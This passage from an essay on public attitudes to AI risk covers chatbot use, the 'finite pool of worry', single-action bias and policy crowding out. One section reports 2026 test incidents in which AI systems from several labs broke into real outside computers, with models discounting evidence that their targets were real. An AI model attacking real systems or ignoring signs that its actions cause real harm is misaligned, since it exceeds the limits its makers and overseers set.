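Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though many rarely used them. All participants had to improve a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judge two essays on universal basic income and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use it.

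Afterwards, 49 percent of those who had worked alone agreed that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity", compared with about 39 percent of those who had used ChatGPT. Support for government limits on some uses of AI was 8 points lower in the ChatGPT group. The two groups were about equally likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology.

Ten points is a large effect for a survey that took about half an hour, and the tasks had little to do with threats to humanity. The change may be partly reasonable, since anyone who had pictured AI as a hostile robot learned something by using it as a helpful editing tool. But the session also showed people that a machine could do office work they might have thought needed a person, which is a reason to take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously. The reassurance seems to have had the stronger effect. The researchers asked their questions straight after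 the tasks, so the change may not have lasted. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* also notes that the results reflect mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted these tools.

Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, found something similar in a laboratory, where three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI. Acceptance rose more when people explored what the chatbot could do, with some guidance, than when they used it for practical tasks. The researchers worry that such sessions encourage uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. So people may feel better about AI even if they come to think it more capable, although someone who fears losing control of AI would see those abilities as part of the danger.

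Many uneventful sessions are weak evidence even about today's chatbots. Suppose a chatbot does something alarming in one session out of 10,000. If Ruth uses it 500 times a year, she has a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing alarming all year. If the company that runs it handles a million sessions a day, it would see about a hundred cases daily. Ruth learns even less from her sessions about future AI agents that act for weeks without supervision.

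Over longer periods, people may come to feel less strongly about AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. The sample is small, and the study had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't show that using AI caused these changes.

If using AI reassured people strongly and lastingly, the public should have become less worried as chatbots spread, but it didn't. According to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT, to 9 percent in June 2026. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) likewise reports that people became less accepting of AI between two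 waves of a survey. Something else outweighed any reassurance people got from using chatbots, and news coverage is an obvious candidate.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI systems had entered the real computers of outside organisations during tests. These incidents resemble floods more than chatbot sessions do, because they are small examples of something that people who warn about AI catastrophe fear, AI systems acting outside the limits their makers set. Unlike floods, they harmed hardly anybody and hardly anybody saw them happen, so almost everyone learned about them from the news.

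When people press buttons separately in an experiment, most see no loss and a few see one. But nearly everyone sees a loss reported in the news on the same day, and few stories mention how many tests ended without trouble. Such an incident could therefore raise concern across a whole country at once, and might make people too worried for a while.

As with floods, the effect should depend on what people blame. According to Anthropic's own account, published in September, its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged that the models behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Carl can blame the person who made the configuration mistake, much as he blames the county for the culvert, while Ruth can conclude that the AI should have stopped when it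 saw that evidence.

Pollsters have little before-and-after evidence on whether the incidents changed people's minds. The second Annenberg survey ended on July 19 and Pew's latest was in June, so both mostly describe opinion before the incidents. The September polls found a great deal of worry but mostly asked new questions. Quinnipiac asked about daily life in both March and September and got similar answers, but that question is a poor measure of fears for humanity, because someone can find AI useful every day and still be alarmed by the break-ins.

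Opinion had also shifted on one question before the incidents. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, and the increase was just as large among people who answered both surveys. Heavy users opposed them about as much as non-users did. People can see a data centre being built nearby or read that one is planned, and they don't learn how it will affect their electricity bills from using a chatbot, however helpful it is.

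If the break-ins affected concern the way British heatwaves did, any concern they added should already be fading by December, unless new incidents have kept it up. Meanwhile, people go on using chatbots. If Ruth has used one twice every working day since the start of October, she has had more than ninety sessions, and very probably nothing went wrong in any of them.

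## Whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another

The AI break-ins reached the news in a year when Americans were also worried about prices, health care and a war with Iran. If people have a finite pool of worry, those troubles should have left them less worried about AI, and any worry about AI should have reduced their worry about something else. Some critics of extinction warnings make a narrower version of this claim, that fear of a future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now.

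### Feelings, thoughts and time

People who say that threats compete can mean three different things. Suppose Ruth, who is very worried about climate change, learns that her mother has had a stroke. If her capacity for worry is limited, climate change will frighten her less, even when she thinks about it. If her attention is limited, she will think about climate change less often, but it will frighten her just as much when she does. If her time and money are limited, she may give up the evening she had set aside to write to her congressman, although she thinks and worries about climate change as much as before.

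Time and money are certainly limited, for both Ruth and Congress, and attention must be too, at least from minute to minute. It is much less obvious that worry is limited, because a person can apparently fear two things at once.

If only attention is limited, a campaigner's reminder about climate change should bring Ruth's concern straight back. If worry itself is limited, the reminder will either fail or make her less worried about something else.

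### Farmers and a recession

The idea of a "finite pool of worry" began as Linville and Fischer's claim about how people cope with several bad events, and the Association for Psychological Science credits them with coining the phrase. Weber and her colleagues applied the idea to competing risks and tested it on farmers in the Argentine Pampas.

In the experiment, which Weber described in 2006, farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios. Only the second included a forecast of bad growing weather. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and the price of their crops. With the forecast, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the forecast contained no news about politics. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −.5 in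 both scenarios.

This is better evidence than most polls because the same people answered twice. But a farmer who has just read an alarming forecast might rate his worry about politics a 6 instead of a 7 because it now looks small by comparison, without feeling any calmer about the government. The correlation may only show that farmers have different problems. One with good irrigation has less to fear from a drought and may worry most about taxes. Weber's account also gives no figures for changes in the other two worries, which should also have fallen if the pool were limited.

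The 2008 recession was a larger test. Weber and the British psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh both concluded that it had displaced some concern about climate change. According to Whitmarsh, the displacement took the form of doubt, as people came to see the problem as less real or less severe.

A country changes in many ways during a recession, though, so it helps to compare people the recession hurt with people it didn't. E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* describes a 2017 study, co-written by Matto Mildenberger, that followed about 1,000 Americans from 2008 to 2011. Local unemployment, falling house prices and self-reported hardship made no significant difference to their views on climate change. Support for climate policy fell among those whose members of Congress had voted against environmental measures, which suggests they were following politicians.

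*Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) partly reconciles the conflicting findings. Using a large survey that interviewed the same Americans repeatedly, it found that economic conditions mattered to the climate concern of people in the labour force and hardly at all to anyone else's. This could mean that worrying about their jobs left workers less able to worry about the climate. But workers also have more to lose from a climate policy that slows the economy, so they may have been weighing the costs.

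### A new worry arrives

COVID-19 was a better test than the recession, because it arrived suddenly and frightened people almost everywhere at once.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 British residents about climate change in April 2019, then asked 1,858 of them the same questions in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the United Kingdom, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change, but for the world, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent chose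 climate change.

Climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British emissions target also made news between the two surveys, and might have raised concern enough to hide a fall. The researchers checked whether people who had heard about such events had changed their views more than others, and found no sign of it. A bigger problem is that the surveys measured what people believed rather than how they felt. Ruth could still believe that climate change is extremely serious during a month when she is too frightened for her mother to feel anything about it. Evensen and colleagues recommend that future studies measure emotion more directly.

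In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues surveyed people in six cities in the United States, Italy and China to track how much they worried about and paid attention to COVID-19, climate change, terrorism and economic problems. They also measured attention on Twitter and in the news. As worry about and attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. People who were more worried about one tended to be more worried about the other. A large survey that followed Americans over time gave the same result. The team concluded that attention to threats may be finite but that there is limited evidence that worry is. Weber co-wrote this paper and Whitmarsh co-wrote the British study, so both have published evidence against a hypothesis that their earlier work had supported.

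Results from elsewhere vary, but most changes are small. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) followed 7,998 Norwegians in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. According to a literature review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, the Norwegian study found a small fall in climate concern, while another team found a rise across several European countries.

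People did, however, give the environment slightly lower priority. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, compared the same British people's answers in November 2019 and June 2020, the month of Evensen and colleagues' second survey. On a scale from 0 (put the economy first) to 10 (put the environment first), their answers moved about 0.28 points towards the economy on average. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. Despite the article's title, these questions measure priority rather than concern.

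| Where | What the researchers measured | Change during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | How serious people thought climate change was | Almost none |
| United Kingdom | Whether people put the environment or the economy first | 0.28 points towards the economy, out of 10 |
| United States, Italy, China | Worry about climate change | No fall |
| United States, Italy, China | Attention to climate change | Fell |
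| Norway | Concern about climate change | Small fall |

Financial circumstances explain some of the British shift better than emotion does. People who felt secure before the pandemic but then feared they couldn't pay their bills moved strongly towards prioritising the economy. People who were unemployed both before and after it began moved towards prioritising the environment, although they presumably had as much to worry about. Beiser-McGrath suggests that people were protecting what they stood to lose.

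### Why tweets and surveys can disagree

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, analyzed nearly 19 million tweets posted between 2019 and 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The researchers took this as support for a finite pool of worry (Stony Brook University, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022).

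The fall in the number of tweets is real. Evensen and colleagues found it in Britain too, in the same article in which they reported steady concern. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of British tweets in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064 percent over the next six months. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5 percent of the total. If they had displaced every other subject equally, the climate share would have fallen only to 0.143 percent. (Many tweets about the pandemic won't have used the word, of course, and lockdowns also stopped the marches that had given people something to post about.)

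Pollsters ask people how they feel about climate change, whereas people tweet about it only if it is already on their minds. If attention is finite but worry isn't, one would therefore expect a new threat to reduce tweets about climate change without reducing worry about it.

The drop in fear and anger is harder to explain this way, but the mix of people posting could have changed. Suppose ordinary people post 60 angry tweets about the climate each week and scientists post 40 unemotional ones. Then a pandemic begins, and two thirds of the ordinary people's tweets disappear while the scientists post as before. Now 20 of the 60 remaining tweets are angry, so the angry share has fallen from 60 to 33 percent, though nobody has become calmer about the climate. Researchers also infer emotion from words, usually with software that scores tweets against a list of emotional terms, and this can miss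 fear in a plainly worded tweet.

Timing could matter as well. Smirnov and Hsieh matched tweets to the daily number of cases, while the British surveys were fourteen months apart. If emotional resources refill, as Linville and Fischer proposed, a bad week could lower people's worry about the climate without affecting a survey taken the following month. A follow-up study of climate tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, even after controlling for hurricanes, wildfires, the 2020 election and news coverage of the climate. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. People may have got used to the virus, so each new wave upset them less.

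### People who worry about everything

*Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* surveyed 517 young people in the United Kingdom. Those who worried more often about one thing tended to report every other worry in the survey more often too, from money to the pandemic. The correlation between worry about climate change and worry about politics was .455.

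If people who worry more about one threat also worry more about others, that is only weak evidence against a finite pool of worry. People who spend more on food also tend to spend more on holidays because they are richer, but each of them still has a limited budget. Similarly, an anxious person may have a bigger pool of worry than a calm one. Only changes within the same person can show whether one worry displaces another.

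The same problem affects a more dramatic result from Ukraine. In autumn 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 adults by telephone, asking how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Contrary to the finite pool hypothesis, 56 percent of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44 percent of those it had affected least.

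Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that living through one disaster makes people more alert to others. That may be true, but they surveyed people only once and had no answers from before the war. People who choose the most extreme answer to one question may do the same on the next. Some respondents may also have been thinking of damage the war did to the environment.

All of these findings could fit the finite pool hypothesis if most people's pools weren't full, because COVID-19 could then add to their worry without displacing any. Evensen and colleagues similarly propose that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pools that newer worries can't displace. But unless someone can say how much worry fills a pool, it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

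### Headlines about extinction

Shortly after the Center for AI Safety released its 2023 statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Political scientists at the University of Zurich later tested the idea behind this advice in the study mentioned earlier, which found that people were more concerned about present harms than about threats to humanity.

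In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments that they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as biased decisions, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but be similar in style.

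Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much impact it would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
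| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual significance threshold, three or four would look true by luck even if all were false, so the table shows which results survived a correction for this. Only one result looks like distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought that present harms would have less impact, but this effect was gone in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines had the opposite effect, making people think AI more capable of causing present harms. This makes sense, because a story about a machine that could overpower humanity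 makes it easier to believe that a machine could take someone's job.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people think less of AI's present harms. It is much weaker evidence about worry, because Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. People can rate any number of dangers as likely and serious, even if they can only worry about a few. Ruth's ratings would show whether she still believed her bookkeeping job was at risk, but not whether she had stopped worrying about it. In at least one experiment, the researchers also asked how important other social issues were. The answers would help show whether AI competes with those issues for concern, but the main article doesn't report them.

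### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Many critics of extinction warnings are more concerned about the effect on newsrooms, foundations and parliaments than on individual readers.

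Critics of the focus on extinction argue that journalists, funders and lawmakers have limited time, and that extinction takes up a large share of it because it is the most dramatic subject. That leaves less time for biased hiring software, fraud and surveillance. In their view, AI companies don't mind, because rules aimed at hypothetical future machines don't restrict their current business. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie add in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on one threat. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the extinction thesis primarily an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism (making money from people's personal data) and from the concentration of computing power in a few hands.

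An online survey in which people read five headlines can't help settle how worry about extinction affects institutions. Participants don't decide what goes on the front page, and they see the headlines once, while a minister may hear about extinction every week for a year. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

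Defenders of the warnings reply that critics often skip a step in their argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks of each supposed effect whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts against present harms. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the talk, and more investment needn't mean less effort against present harms. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a real distraction.

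Events can be cited on both sides of the argument over whether worry about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with rights, fairness and democracy. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. A few days earlier, though, and five months after the extinction statement, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation also increased its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, has since said that he was wrong about distraction,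 partly because the two camps' campaigns had often helped each other.

The two sides could sometimes agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Suppose a congressional committee spends eight days a year on AI, all on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it spends fourteen days on AI, five of them on catastrophe. A critic could call this distraction because present harms now get less than two thirds of the committee's time on AI, even though they get nine days instead of eight. Whether anyone has lost out depends on where the six extra days came from, and they may have come from a subject unrelated to AI.

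Worry about jobs and scams might also leave less room for worry about catastrophe, but Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on whether extinction headlines reduce worry about present harms. The plan by Trippenbach and colleagues to campaign on jobs and children instead of extinction can reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the two kinds of worry support each other, or at least if lawmakers treat them as one subject.

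### Whether AI competes with climate, war and prices

Climate change seems to have lost ground to other problems since 2022. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports a survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52 percent named war among their top three concerns and 31 percent named climate change. In the countries that took part in both 2022 and 2025, the gap between the leading concern and climate change grew from 12 to 16 points. Sustainability Magazine's *Ipsos* (2025) likewise describes climate change falling behind war and the cost of living. But these are rankings, and climate change can fall in a ranking without anyone worrying less about it. The same is true of the recession polls that Shome and Marx cited.

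AI can't yet have displaced much concern about other problems, at least in the United States. So few of Gallup's respondents named technology as the country's main problem that AI can have lowered the share naming inflation or the environment by at most one percentage point.

It is harder to say whether war and prices lower AI's rank among national problems. They clearly rank above it, but AI might rank just as low in a peaceful and prosperous year, because many people don't think of it as a national problem. In September, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI, even though the war and the economy were also near the top of their lists. People seem to have been able to worry about AI despite their other worries, though we can't tell from this how much more they would have worried about it in a quieter year.

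Liberals could provide a better test, since many more of them fear that AI could end humanity than did in 2023. If worry is limited, people who became more afraid of AI over those years should have become less afraid of something else, and climate change is an obvious candidate. Researchers could check by repeating their questions with people they interviewed about both subjects in 2023, then comparing those whose fear of AI grew with those whose fear didn't. They should ask about worry, attention and priority separately, because the pandemic studies found these can move in different directions.

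The test would also have to allow for overlap between the problems. AI data centres use a lot of electricity, so people who worry about the climate or their bills have an extra reason to worry about AI. Ruth might oppose a data centre near her town because of the climate, her bills and AI, and cover all three in one letter to her congressman. If she wanted to write about extinction instead, she would need a second letter and probably another evening to write it.

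## Whether one small response reduces further action

Suppose Ruth writes to her congressman about the risk of human extinction from AI, then does nothing more about AI for a year. She may not have had time to do more. But if Weber is right about single-action bias, writing the letter may also have made her less worried, and so removed her motivation to do anything else. If many people respond this way, an easy petition could reduce the pressure for stronger measures.

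### Why people stop after one step

After her basement flooded, Ruth bought a pump but took no other precautions, not even moving her remaining photographs upstairs, which would have taken an hour. On Weber's account, worry led her to buy the pump, and buying it relieved the worry that would have led her to do more.

She might instead have judged correctly that one step was enough. Suppose a flood would cost her $5,000 and has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, so her expected loss is $200 a year. If the pump cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $25. A flood wall costing $100 a year would then be a waste of money, however worried she was. But she should still have moved the photographs.

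Another possible reason for stopping is moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. If Ruth gives up a flight for the climate, she may feel free to drive to work instead of taking the bus. She could be just as worried as before but think she has done her share.

A researcher can't tell which explanation is right just by counting Ruth's precautions. To show single-action bias, the researcher would have to find that her worry fell after the first step and that another step was still worth taking.

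### Farmers and flood-prone homes

In Weber's surveys of Illinois farmers, finding a technique they liked seemed to make farmers less aware of their other options, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. The surveys didn't show that this made farmers less worried, since a farmer can stop looking for options and still be worried.

Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, looked for the bias in the Argentine planting experiment that Weber had used to support the finite pool of worry. Fourteen farmers rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision, such as which crops to plant and how to sell them. If one response reduced the urge to make others, farmers who planned to concentrate on one decision should have planned to neglect the rest, especially after reading a forecast of a dry spring.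 The team found no sign of this, but fourteen farmers are too few to rule it out. The team also noted that imagining an action may not relieve worry the way taking it does.

The same project did find that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −.52) and less likely to have bought crop insurance (−.47). *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) cites these farm practices as evidence for the bias but doesn't mention the failed experiment. The correlations are weak evidence, because the team examined many relationships in a small group. A farmer with stored grain also has something to sell after a bad harvest, so he may need insurance less.

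A much larger survey, *One and done?* (Noll, Filatova and Need, 2022), points the other way. It asked 4,688 households in flood-prone areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands about eight structural changes to their homes, such as raising the ground floor or installing a pump. Households that had already made more of these changes were more likely to plan another.

This link was generally small until the researchers adjusted for how many other changes each household planned, and that adjustment may exaggerate it. For example, two households might each be considering a pump and planning three of the seven other changes on the list. A household that has made no changes is passing over four of the seven, while one that has already made four is planning everything left and will probably want the pump too. People whose homes often flood also have more reason to take every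 step. The survey is therefore better evidence that one step doesn't usually stop people than that it encourages them.

Weber's explanation also requires that acting reduces worry. The doctoral thesis *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?* tested something close to this by surveying 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand five times, a month apart. It concluded that acting is unlikely to reduce climate anxiety. Anxiety is usually more severe than worry, so a small step might still calm someone who is only mildly worried.

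### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than it once seemed. Two meta-analyses put the average effect at just over 0.3 standard deviations, but Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for missing studies in two ways and got estimates of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.18. They suspect that the first may be too low and the second too high. Of three large replication attempts, two found no effect, and the third, with 3,134 people, found an effect of 0.15.

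Licensing may also be the wrong explanation for why people don't take a second helpful step. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 effects from 31,242 people. A good deed reliably made people behave worse only in studies that gave them a chance to do something bad, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25). It didn't reliably make them less likely to do another good deed. Not writing a second letter to a congressman is more like skipping a good deed than like cheating.

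In studies, people who first received a small request for help were more likely to agree to a larger one, with an effect size of 0.44 standard deviations. For example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

Licensing may depend on having an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 people and found an effect of 0.51 when others were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. Perhaps people who have shown others that they are good feel less need to show it again. That could apply to signing an open letter, but seems unlikely to apply to changing a privacy setting that nobody else sees.

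### From recycling to politics

Most research on spillover asks whether one environmentally friendly action changes others. *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 63 effects from 38 studies and 26,613 people. Efforts to promote one action raised people's intentions to take others by an estimated 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just included zero. The analysis found strong evidence of no effect on behaviour, with an estimated change of 0.01 standard deviations and a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.16.

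The averages from Geiger and colleagues don't test Weber's idea very well. By far the largest study, with 17,636 people, was about a charge on plastic bags, which people can avoid just to save money, without any worry. Geiger and colleagues also left out studies that measured only attitudes, so the averages don't show whether recycling reduces support for a carbon tax.

*Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* (2026) studied 2,778 Australians using surveys from each year between 2021 and 2024. The surveys covered habits such as recycling and cycling to work, collective actions such as signing petitions, and support for policies such as electric-vehicle mandates, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026).

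*Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (Lyne, 2026) describes a four-year study in which people who did more in their own lives in any given year also did more collectively and supported climate policy more. But when a person's own actions increased, their collective action and policy support didn't reliably rise or fall the following year. The researchers also found no evidence that people did less because they felt they had done enough or had become less worried. Collective action and policy support declined slightly over the four years, but personal habits stayed fairly stable, so growing habits can't explain the decline. The researchers suspect the cost of living contributed to it.

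Yearly surveys would miss relief that lasted two weeks. Many respondents had probably been recycling for years before 2021, so the study provides little evidence about what happens just after a worried person first acts.

People who feel they have done enough don't necessarily do less. The Institute for Public Relations summarises three surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2022, in which reminding people of their past climate-friendly behaviour made them more likely to think they had done enough. The reminders didn't make them less willing to act collectively, and increased their support for a carbon tax paid by companies. But Stanford (2025) reports that teaching people only about personal behaviour can make them less willing to vote or protest over the climate.

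### When a cheap policy weakens support for a strong one

People can also lose interest in a strong policy without having acted themselves. In policy crowding out, offering a cheap measure lowers support for a costlier and more effective one.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, describes an online experiment by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein. People who learned about a scheme linking electricity customers to renewable sources became less supportive of a carbon tax. When the researchers told people that the scheme would cut emissions only a little, support for the tax didn't fall, and people didn't like the scheme any less. In another experiment Raimi describes, crowding out was strongest when people thought voluntary energy savings had made enough progress towards climate goals.

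The problem in these experiments seems to have been a false belief about the cheap measure. Someone who thinks a painless scheme will do most of what is needed has good reason to oppose a tax. Correcting that belief should help, but it would do little for Ruth if she had stopped acting because she felt calmer.

Raimi says that crowding-out effects are often small and don't appear everywhere. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), a survey experiment on agriculture, found the effect after people thought about low-cost ways to cut emissions. UNSW (2025) describes an experiment in Iran and Australia in which people saw messages about either government policies or individual action. According to Medianet (2025), Australian students who saw more individual actions tended to support large-scale change more strongly. Other Australians saw personal action as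 a partial substitute for large-scale change but still strongly supported it.

Raimi says that promoting plastic recycling to students lowered their support for a campus nature fund, but Ferguson and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as one in which recycling raised support. Raimi's account is probably more reliable, since Raimi helped run the experiment.

To avoid crowding out, Raimi recommends promoting actions that resemble the policy one wants, such as buying an efficient car if the goal is fuel-efficiency rules. This may work for personal actions, but people treated a renewable-energy scheme as a replacement for a carbon tax even though both aim to cut emissions from energy. Telling people how little the scheme would achieve seems a more dependable remedy.

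### Petitions, pledges and declarations

None of these studies was about AI, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Individuals sign petitions and opt out of data use, while companies make voluntary pledges, governments sign non-binding declarations, and either may introduce age checks for chatbots.

Suppose Ruth signs a petition for independent safety tests of AI models. Experiments on small requests suggest that signing makes her more likely to agree if the organisers later ask her to write a letter. But if she never hears from them again, she may stop there simply because she doesn't know what else to do.

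She might instead change a setting so that an AI company can't train its models on her conversations. This protects her privacy but doesn't reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI. Single-action bias seems more plausible here than with the petition, because a step that addresses only part of a vague worry about "AI" might relieve all of it. But if she was worried only about her privacy, she has good reason to stop.

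A chatbot age check requires nothing of Ruth beyond perhaps proving her age, so crowding out is the more relevant danger. Voters could conclude that the government had "dealt with AI", which is how Trippenbach and colleagues feared their campaign might stall. The climate experiments suggest that campaigners could guard against this by saying, while they are still asking for the age check, how little it would do to prevent a catastrophe.

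In the AI Policy Institute's question about data centres, support for a local ban dropped once safety rules were on offer. It is hard to tell whether this was crowding out, since anyone who wanted a ban mainly because there were no rules had a good reason to change their mind.

A voluntary company pledge that reduces risk directly could still increase it overall by making a binding law less likely. Suppose a law on safety testing would remove 20 percent of the risk of catastrophe, and a pledge would remove 1 percent. If the pledge lowers the chance of the law by more than 5 percentage points, it increases the risk overall. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a pledge might even make a law more likely by showing that the tests are practical.

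Single-action bias can't explain a government's inaction in the way it might explain Ruth's. A government doesn't feel worry that a declaration could relieve. Its officials do, but they also have to deal with lobbyists, elections and other countries. A non-binding declaration may be all that the most reluctant country will sign. A company may make a pledge as a deliberate strategy to avoid a law.

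In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Three months later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and that same week governments signed a non-binding declaration at a summit in Britain. The companies' commitments didn't prevent these later steps, although they may have made Congress less likely to pass a law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the change of president explains that better than a belief that the problem had been solved.

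Psychology can still matter because voters may press their representatives less if they think a pledge is enough. Policymakers can make the same mistake. Raimi notes that they sometimes think weak climate measures are as effective as a carbon tax.

### How to test this on AI

To test single-action bias, researchers could recruit people who say they are very worried about losing control of AI. A randomly chosen half would receive a real petition for independent safety tests, and the other half would read the same arguments with nothing to sign. Everyone would rate their worry immediately and again a week later, and then get the chance to spend twenty minutes writing to their representative.

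If Weber is right, people offered the petition should be less worried and write fewer letters. If they write fewer letters but are just as worried, licensing becomes more plausible. The experiments on small requests suggest they would write more letters. The researchers should compare everyone offered the petition with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose to sign probably care more already. They would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

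Researchers would also have to account for people who stop because they expect the petition to succeed. They could tell some participants that petitions like this rarely change policy. But that might make participants doubt that letters work either, so researchers should also ask them how much good they think each step would do.

A second experiment could test crowding out by asking people whether they support a law requiring safety tests. One group would hear only about the law. A second would also hear that companies had pledged to do the tests voluntarily, and a third would hear about both the pledge and the companies' freedom to drop it at any time. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, people in the second group probably thought the pledge was more binding than it was.

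## When paying little attention is rational

Anyone who thinks a company's safety pledge is binding could check in ten minutes, but hardly anyone will. Most of the explanations so far would involve a quirk of the mind. Economists would say more simply that the answer may be worth less to people than ten minutes of their attention.

Rational inattention is a model in which people choose how much to learn because their attention is limited. The economist Christopher Sims set out its best-known version in 2003, hoping to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to publicly available economic news. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review the research since then and stress that people mostly have access to the information they need but lack the capacity to take it in, so putting more of it online doesn't solve the problem.

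### The price of attention

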